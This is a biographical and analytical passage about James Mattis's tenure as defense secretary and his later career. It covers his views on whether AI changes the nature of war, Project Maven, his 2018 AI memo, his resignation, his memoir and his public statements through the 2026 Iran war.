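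The summary listed artificial intelligence, robotics, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology among the new technologies that the Pentagon expected to need to win future wars. Much of this technology would come from commercial companies, so rivals could buy it too, and the American lead might shrink. The summary predicted that this technology would change society and, ultimately, "the character of war", but did not suggest that it would change war's nature.

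The strategy's effect on spending was modest. In 2017 Mattis and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told Congress that the Pentagon's budget needed to grow 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation. Congress raised spending for 2018 and 2019, but the Pentagon's plans included no comparable growth after that. The commission calculated that legal caps had cut basic defense budgets from 2012 to 2019 by a net $539 billion compared with the last plan Robert Gates drew up as secretary. Spending on new equipment had fallen $200 billion short by 2017, and the Pentagon's latest five-year plan would restore only $20 billion of that. If the caps returned in 2020 and 2021, the Pentagon could lose another $171 billion.

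The commission approved of Mattis's priorities but thought he had not explained how to achieve them, and it warned that the United States might lose a war against China or Russia. O'Hanlon found that the services had mostly kept their old purchasing plans and used the extra money to buy a bit more of everything. By the end of 2018, then, Mattis had changed the Pentagon's stated priorities much more than its purchases.

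### Islamic State, North Korea, Afghanistan and Iran

Mattis inherited the war against ISIS. In May 2017, after leading a review, he announced two changes that Trump had approved. Commanders in the field could make more decisions themselves, and they would surround ISIS fighters in their strongholds instead of pushing them from one city to the next. By January 2018 the Pentagon considered the group's territorial state defeated. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the American-led coalition killed as many as 6,000 civilians in Iraq and Syria during 2017. When critics suggested that the administration had loosened the rules on the use of force, Mattis replied that the military did "everything humanly possible" to spare innocent people. But surrounding fighters in a city also traps its residents, so the new tactic could raise the death toll even if the rules stayed the same.

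Mattis combined threats against North Korea with support for diplomacy. He promised an "effective and overwhelming" response to any use of nuclear weapons, and in June 2017 he said that the United States would win a war there "at great cost". Trump set the policy himself, trading threats with Kim Jong-un in 2017 and meeting him in Singapore in 2018. The journalist Bob Woodward later wrote that Mattis had feared Trump would order a nuclear strike. Woodward described Mattis sleeping in gym clothes in case of an emergency call at night, and praying at the National Cathedral that there would be no war (Shane, 2024, *Mattis feared Trump would order a surprise nuclear strike, book claims*). Trump denounced Woodward's book.

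Mattis was more successful on Afghanistan. He told senators in June 2017 that the United States was "not winning", and that summer he, Dunford and the field commander persuaded a reluctant Trump to send more troops. Although Obama's advisers had thought Mattis too eager for a fight with Iran, he told the Senate in October 2017 that staying in the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program served American interests. Trump withdrew from it anyway in May 2018.

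### The question about artificial intelligence

Mattis had long held that the nature of war does not change. On the flight from Europe on February 17, 2018, a reporter also asked him whether, if war is essentially human, AI would make it less human or not human at all. Mattis called it a great question.

Mattis began by defining war's nature and its character. He said its nature was like water, always the same compound, and listed its ingredients as equipment, technology, courage, competence, fear and cowardice, which together made war fundamentally unpredictable. Its character kept adapting to the technology and terrain of the time. Including technology in both definitions made it harder than necessary to answer whether new machines could change war's nature, since they could do so only if technology were part of that nature.

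Mattis thought drones were badly misnamed as "unmanned" aircraft. One person flies the drone, another looks over the pilot's shoulder, and others study its video and decide whether to load it with bombs or cameras. He thought a drone probably took more people to fly than an ordinary airplane. He considered AI "fundamentally different" because its machines learn and adapt quickly and people more or less just release them.

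Mattis did not know whether that would remove part of war's nature, because a person would still have to do something, even if only to "open the garage door and let them out". He argued that if war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" while everyone watched, it would no longer serve a political purpose, and that conflict was a social problem that needed human solutions. He was leaving the subject to the Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology experts who advised the Pentagon, because they had thought about it for 20 years and did not share the military's "legacy mindset". He said he was "certainly questioning" his original premise that the nature of war would not change, but did not have the answers yet.

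Aaron Mehta, who covered the Pentagon for Defense News, reported this as a sign that one of Mattis's settled conclusions might no longer hold. But Mattis was leaving the question open rather than changing his mind, and he said more than once that he could not answer it.

Mattis's own argument suggests that the nature of war would not change. If a person still decides to open the garage door, war remains a human and political act. If nobody decides anything, the fighting serves no policy, so it would not be war under Clausewitz's definition of war as a continuation of policy.

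But this argument preserves the definition without helping much to predict what would happen. A government could launch a fully automated attack for a clear political reason and then only watch, just as it can lay a minefield and leave. Political purpose depends less on who does the fighting than on whether leaders can stop or redirect it when their aims change. The argument also leaves out most of the elements Mattis listed. Machines feel no fear and need no courage, so a battle between them would lack things he considered essential, even if politicians had ordered it. Unpredictability, which he had stressed in his 2008 memorandum, would probably remain, since two sides with machines that learn would each try to surprise the other.

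### Project Maven, the AI memo and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Mattis's deputies started the two main AI programs of his time in office. In April 2017, Deputy Secretary Robert Work, who had stayed on from the Obama administration, set up Project Maven to analyze drone video with machine learning, because the military was collecting far more footage than people could watch. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, military leaders credited Maven with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets.

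Google worked on Project Maven until employee protests led it to announce in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Officials other than Mattis led the public defense of military AI. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* that engineers who refused to work on Maven would not keep AI out of war. *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare* (Broadway, 2018) reported that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the technology "an infant" in April 2018 but argued that the United States could not leave its advantages to others.

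By the Iran war of 2026, Maven had grown into a targeting system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, Mattis's old headquarters, used Anthropic's Claude model through Palantir's Maven software to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They warn that operators could defer to the software too readily when its recommendations are polished and include exact coordinates. This danger falls between the two situations Mattis described, drones run by large crews and war on automatic pilot.

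Mattis's clearest personal act on AI was a May 2018 memo to Trump, which The New York Times obtained and reported on that August. He warned that the United States was not keeping pace with China, which in 2017 had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Trump forget Google focus on national security* (2018) recounted that he quoted an article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and asked for a national strategy and a presidential commission. He wanted the commission to inspire a "whole of country" effort so that the United States would lead in the broader "transformation of the human condition" as well as in defense.

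The White House had announced an AI committee on May 10, shortly before the memo, according to MeriTalk's *Mattis urged AI strategy earlier this year report says*. The committee was to advise on research and development, but Mattis was asking for something much larger, a national AI strategy. In June his second deputy, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Edwards (2018), in *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy*, described as an office to oversee AI projects across the Pentagon and the armed services.

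Congress, rather than Trump, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in the defense act for 2019. Pentagon documents released to EPIC (2020), a privacy group, record a transfer of $10 million to the commission. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, about six weeks after Mattis left. The order did not name China, the rival at the center of Mattis's memo, but the AI strategy that the Pentagon published a day later did. A passage quoted in Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) closely follows Mattis's 2018 defense strategy. Mattis had warned that without steady investment the country would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", and his successors used the same words to describe the result of failing to adopt AI. The order met part of Mattis's request, but nothing in the public record shows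 that his memo caused it.

### The resignation

On December 19, 2018, Trump announced he was withdrawing American troops from Syria, against the advice of his national security officials. Mattis had recently said the troops would stay after the defeat of ISIS to keep it from regrouping. A withdrawal would abandon the Syrian Kurdish fighters whom the United States had openly armed since May 2017. The next day, Mattis went to the White House and tried to change Trump's mind. When he failed, he handed in his resignation.

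Mattis did not mention Syria in his resignation letter. He first argued that American strength depended on alliances and that the country could not protect its interests without treating its allies with respect, citing NATO, which Trump often disparaged, and the coalition against ISIS. He then called for a "resolute and unambiguous" approach to China and Russia and repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from his defense strategy about their wish to shape a world that fits their authoritarian model. He wrote that Trump had the right to a secretary "whose views are better aligned" with his own, so Mattis should step down. This followed the orthodox view of civilian control, since Mattis accepted that the president could decide against him, but it was also a public rebuke because he had just listed the views they did not share.

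Mattis offered to stay until February 28, 2019, to give the Senate time to confirm a successor. News coverage focused on the letter's criticism of Trump, who grew angry and three days later moved the departure up to January 1. Shanahan became acting secretary. On January 2 Trump told reporters that he had "essentially fired" Mattis. John Kelly, who was Trump's chief of staff when Mattis resigned and had been Mattis's assistant commander in Iraq in 2003, later denied that Trump had fired Mattis or asked him to resign. The letter supports Kelly's account, though Trump did cut the time between Mattis's resignation and his departure from ten weeks to twelve days.

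## Books, statements and public positions since 2019

Mattis avoided judging Donald Trump in public for 17 months after he left the Pentagon. During that time, in September 2019, he published *Call Sign Chaos: Learning to Lead*, a memoir he had begun with Bing West in 2013.

### *Call Sign Chaos*

The memoir has three parts, which follow Mattis's career as his commands grew. In direct leadership, from a platoon to a battalion, the leader knows almost everyone. In executive leadership, from a regiment to an expeditionary force, he knows only his main subordinates. Strategic leadership covers the major regional commands, where a general also deals with presidents and foreign governments. Harlan Ullman, a strategist who knows both authors, explained these levels in a column for UPI (2019).

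Mattis's basic rules are his "three Cs" of competence, caring and conviction, as the Washington Independent Review of Books' review, *Call Sign Chaos*, recounts. Caring could require harshness, as when he fired a foreign admiral at NATO who kept mistreating his staff after Mattis had counseled him, according to Eric Chase's review, *Call Sign Chaos*.

Mattis's main lesson for larger commands is to state the commander's intent and leave the method to subordinates. On the 2003 drive to Baghdad, he gave his division two principles. The first was to keep moving, and the second was "keep your honor clean", which meant doing more than any unit in history to avoid killing civilians.

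Suppose a battalion comes under fire from a town beside the road, and nobody has told its commander whether to fight through or go around. He knows the division must reach Baghdad quickly, so he should not clear the town house by house. Nor should he flatten it with artillery, because he knows families live there. He might leave one company to pin down the defenders while the others drive past. If he then finds an unguarded bridge that a plan written days earlier could not have included, he can take it without asking.

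This works only if subordinates accept the purpose, and Mattis suggests that Colonel Joe Dowdy, whom he fired and does not name, did not fully accept it. He calls Dowdy "a noble and capable officer" who was worn out and reluctant to risk his men. Chase, a retired Marine colonel, finds this convincing, although Dowdy had used the freedom that the method is supposed to give subordinates.

Mattis also urges leaders to read history, because no one person's experience is broad enough. He lists 58 favorite books and describes how he used his reading. In late 2001, for example, he planned to trap Osama bin Laden in the Tora Bora mountains by copying how the Army cornered the Apache leader Geronimo in 1886. General Tommy Franks, then head of Central Command, did not send the Marines, and bin Laden escaped. Mattis calls this the gravest error of the war. The plan was sensible, though nobody can know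 whether it would have worked. David Maxwell (2019), in *SWJ Quick-Look Book Review*, thought this self-study had probably taught Mattis more than any doctoral program could, and he wanted new officers to read Mattis's book.

Mattis argues for alliances in all three parts of the book. "Nations with allies thrive, and those without wither," he writes, and he reprints his resignation letter at the end. His model is George H. W. Bush, who in 1991 assembled a broad coalition, set a limited goal and stopped when he had reached it. Mattis judges later presidents harshly by comparison. George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq stunned him, because he thought Saddam Hussein was already contained and useful as a counterweight to Iran. He calls Barack Obama's withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 "catastrophic" and says he had wanted to keep 18,000 troops there.

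### The missing two years

Trump's name appears four times in Mattis's book *Call Sign Chaos*, all in the first two pages of the prologue, according to a review excerpted on Book Marks. Mattis gives two paragraphs to his 712 days as secretary of defense. He explains that he is old-fashioned and does not write about sitting presidents.

Even Ullman, who compared the book to the writings of Marcus Aurelius, wanted to know how Mattis had arrived at his defense strategy. The New York Review of Books called the memoir "a cop-out" because Mattis presents his whole career as preparation for the Pentagon but does not say how he applied its lessons there. In History News Network's *New Jim Mattis Memoir Avoids Criticizing Trump*, a historian of leadership said that, with an election approaching, this silence was "morally uncourageous".

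The New York Review's critic also thought it inconsistent to attack two former presidents and spare the one then in office, and disputed Mattis's account of the withdrawal from Iraq. Mattis's case against Obama leaves out the important facts that a 2008 agreement, made under Bush, required all American troops to leave by the end of 2011, and that Iraq's political factions wanted them gone.

Mattis had planned the book as a military memoir, which partly explains its scope. But a rule against writing about sitting presidents still allowed him to describe his own work, such as how he chose his staff or divided the budget. Guy Snodgrass, his former chief speechwriter, described some of this in his own book, *Holding the Line*. According to The New York Review of Books's summary, Mattis relied on a small circle of Navy and Marine officers and ignored the Pentagon's civilian policy experts. That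 fits the National Defense Strategy Commission's complaint about muted civilian voices. Snodgrass also wrote that Mattis decided to quit in July 2018, at a private meeting with John Kelly. If so, the Syria withdrawal five months later determined when he left but was not his only reason.

### From silence to the June 2020 statement

Mattis gave his fullest explanation for keeping quiet to Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, in an interview that Defense One reprinted as *The Man Who Couldn’t Take It Anymore* (2019). He cited the French *devoir de réserve*, or duty of silence. He argued that officials who leave over policy should give those who remain a chance to do their jobs, and that attacking an elected commander in chief weakens the country in front of its enemies. But he said his silence was "not eternal". That October, Trump pulled troops out of northern Syria and cleared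 the way for a Turkish attack on the Kurds. Mattis had resigned over much the same issue, but he still declined to criticize the president.

A columnist in The Hill answered that Ash Carter, the former defense secretary whose restraint Mattis had praised, had called Trump offensive and divisive in a memoir. The columnist added that Matthew Ridgway and James Gavin, both respected generals, had spoken out against the Vietnam War. The Washington Examiner's *What Jeffrey Goldberg gets wrong about Jim Mattis* defended Mattis on practical grounds, arguing that a warning from him would only enrage one side and excite the other.

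Mattis ended his silence on June 3, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On June 1, Trump had threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act, an 1807 law that allows a president to use active-duty troops inside the country. That day, federal forces drove peaceful protesters from Lafayette Square, near the White House, and Trump walked across it to be photographed with a Bible outside a church.

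Mattis's statement, "In Union There Is Strength", appeared in *The Atlantic* and is printed in full in Defense One's *James Mattis Denounces Trump as a Threat to the Constitution* (2020). He wrote that he was "angry and appalled". He thought the protesters were right to demand equal justice and that a small number of lawbreakers should not distract from that. He wrote that he had never imagined troops would be ordered to violate their fellow citizens' rights. He rejected then Defense Secretary Mark Esper's description of cities as a "battlespace" because treating them that way would set soldiers against the society they came from. He called Trump the first president in his lifetime who did not even pretend to try to unite Americans.

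Mattis also wrote that the military should act at home only when governors ask for it, and then very rarely. That rule is too strict, because it would have barred President Dwight Eisenhower from sending soldiers to Little Rock in 1957 to enforce school desegregation against the wishes of Arkansas's governor. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued more carefully that week. He accepted that presidents have the authority to use troops at home and asked whether Trump would use it wisely.

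Trump replied on Twitter by calling Mattis "the world's most overrated General" and saying that he and Obama had both had "the honor of firing" him, WHYY's *Former Defense Secretary Mattis issues stunning rebuke of Trump* reported. He also took credit for the nickname "Mad Dog", although the *Los Angeles Times* had used it in 2004.

### Whether retired generals should speak

Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, called Mattis's words "true and honest and necessary and overdue". Scholars of civilian control were more worried. In Defense One's *The Generals Are Speaking Up. Is That a Good Thing?* (2020), Jim Golby, a combat veteran and former West Point professor, warned that if the generals did save the country, it was already lost. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, saw a crisis in civil-military relations because the public gave retired officers so much weight, but she still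 thought those officers had to tell the troops that something was wrong. In *This is Not a Civil-Military Crisis* (2020), Joyner replied that the crisis was that the officers had to speak out at all.

*Let the Generals Speak?* (Brooks and Robinson, 2020) sets out the arguments for and against the retired officers' statements. Supporters argued that the officers had helped prevent an undemocratic use of force and that staying silent would have let Trump use the army for partisan ends. Opponents doubted that the statements had changed anyone's mind and feared that they would lead other retired officers to speak for Trump. Brooks and Robinson concluded that there was no obvious right answer.

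Polls give the opponents some support. Mattis's approval among Republicans fell from 51 percent after his resignation to 21 percent in June 2020, though Trump had been insulting him in the meantime, so the statement may not account for the whole drop. In a June 2019 survey cited by War on the Rocks, only 31 percent of Americans correctly identified Mattis as retired. If most people cannot tell a retired general from a serving one, they may mistake his opinions for the military's.

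His effect on events is just as hard to establish. Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act, but Esper publicly opposed using it on the same day Mattis's statement appeared. Mattis began his case against Trump with the oath he took on joining the military, and so drew on the authority that worried Karlin and Golby. Former cabinet members often criticize presidents, and he could have spoken purely as one of them.

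*Speaking Out* (2023), a study of retired generals and admirals, found that they widely agree they should stay out of partisan politics but disagree about which actions break that rule.

### Alliances, the 2020 election and the firings of 2025

After Joe Biden won the presidency, Mattis returned to the theme of his resignation letter. *Defense In Depth* (Schake, Mattis and colleagues, 2020), published in *Foreign Affairs* on November 23, 2020, urged Biden to remove "America first" from national strategy because in practice it had meant "America alone". Mattis and Schake wrote it with Jim Ellis, a retired admiral, and Joe Felter, a Special Forces veteran. They argued that alliances constrained America's main adversaries more than US military strength did, and that the country should deal with threats before they reached its shores. They considered China the principal threat but wanted the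 United States to seek cooperation with it as well as to deter war.

They also opposed a hasty withdrawal from Afghanistan, where Trump planned to cut the force to 2,500 troops. *Mattis Calls on Biden to Scrap 'America First' Policy* (2020) quotes their objection to the phrase "forever wars", which both Trump and Biden used. They objected because they saw these missions as support for friendly governments. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, which bore out their warning but also showed how little 20 years of such support had achieved.

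The Cato Institute's *No Substitute for Strategy* objected that "defense in depth" means giving up ground to slow an attacker, which allies would be unlikely to welcome when the ground was theirs. Mattis and his co-authors did misuse the term. Cato's more important criticism was that they treated allies as an unqualified good. An ally can also bring quarrels and costs, and a policy of meeting problems wherever they arise needs some way to decide which ones to leave alone.

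On January 3, 2021, Mattis and the nine other living former secretaries of defense published an opinion article in *The Washington Post*. They wrote that the time for questioning the election results had passed and that involving the military in the dispute would be dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional. Burns (2021) noted in *10 former Pentagon chiefs warn Trump on involving military* that they did not name Trump. The signers came from both parties and included Esper, whose language Mattis had criticized seven months earlier. Three days after the article appeared, a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol.

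Mattis's reported view of Trump in 2024 is less well documented than his views in 2020 and 2021, which he gave in signed statements. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Bob Woodward that no one had "ever been as dangerous to this country" as Trump, according to Shane. Woodward later said that Mattis agreed, but this is Woodward's account of a private message.

In February 2025, a month into his second term, Trump fired General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Pete Hegseth, his secretary of defense, then dismissed the head of the Navy, the Air Force's second-ranking officer and the services' top lawyers. Mattis and four other former defense secretaries, William Perry, Leon Panetta, Chuck Hagel and Lloyd Austin, asked Congress for immediate hearings on the firings, Baldor (2025) reported in *Former Pentagon chiefs call for hearings on military leaders’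 firings*. They also wanted senators to refuse to confirm new Pentagon nominees, including Dan Caine, Trump's choice to replace Brown. Hegseth answered that other presidents had changed commanders and that Trump deserved to pick his own team.

The five pointed out that Trump had nominated several of the officers for earlier posts and concluded that the motive was "purely partisan". That conclusion does not follow, since a president can lose confidence in someone he once promoted. The dismissal of the lawyers was a better reason for hearings, because their job includes advising commanders on whether an order is lawful. The Senate confirmed Caine in April.

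### Connected threats

Mattis described his view of the world to the historian Andrew Roberts on a Hoover Institution podcast recorded in early November 2024, before the result of the American election was known. He argued that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had become partners because they resented the United States and believed that democracies were in irreversible decline. He cited a Russian attack on Ukraine's energy system that January, in which he said the Russians had used their own and North Korean missiles, some Chinese technology and about 170 Iranian drones.

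He saw a danger that one partner's war would give the others an opening. If support for Ukraine weakened and Iran advanced in the Middle East, China might decide to blockade Taiwan. "A victory for one is a victory for all," he said, and he thought the same of defeat. The partnership has had limits, however, and neither Russia nor China fought for Iran when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

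Mattis stressed "allies, allies, allies". He called the relationship with India the most important for the United States over the next 50 years and advised patience with India's purchases of Russian arms and oil. To weaken Iran, he proposed widening the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and strengthening Lebanon's army against Hezbollah. He also wanted to begin a 10- to 15-year process toward a Palestinian state, with Arab technocrats running Gaza's ministries under the king of Jordan.

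Mattis also called for a large increase in American military spending, which he said would look like "chump change" compared with the cost of a war with China. He had rejoined the board of the arms maker General Dynamics in 2019.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 23, at the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, Mattis said that the two allies had effectively destroyed Iran's navy and air force but that their aims remained "murky". He said that hitting targets "never makes up for a lack of strategy", according to Axios' *We're in a tough spot*. He had made a similar point in his 2008 memorandum.

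Mattis did not think Trump could simply declare victory and leave, because Iran would then claim to own the Strait of Hormuz and could tax every ship that passed. About 20 percent of the world's oil and seaborne gas normally moves through the strait (Lefebvre, 2026, *Ending Iran war now would cede Hormuz to the enemy*). Only two ships sailed through on March 22, and none the day before.

Escorting tankers would be hard because of the distances. Mattis compared the Texas coast, which he put at 367 miles, with a tanker route of 600 miles down the Gulf and another 100 through the strait. At 15 knots, the trip would take about 40 hours. Iran could fire anti-ship missiles with a range of 100 miles from a pickup truck, so the Navy would have to find small, mobile launchers along a long stretch of coast.

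In 2012 Mattis had expected Iran to begin a war by mining the Strait of Hormuz. S&P Global (2026) reported that he now thought Iran had probably laid no mines, because it wanted to show that it controlled the strait by deciding which ships could pass. He believed that American forces could seize Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, but that doing so would take even more oil off the market and leave the United States occupying the island.

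Trump was more hopeful. That day he postponed strikes on Iranian power plants for five days and said the strait would open "immediately" if talks succeeded. Mattis admitted that he saw few good options. He wanted allies to help with military force and sanctions until Iran agreed to negotiate. More allied warships would share the escort work but face the same missiles along the same coast, so his proposal depended on economic and diplomatic pressure to persuade Iran.
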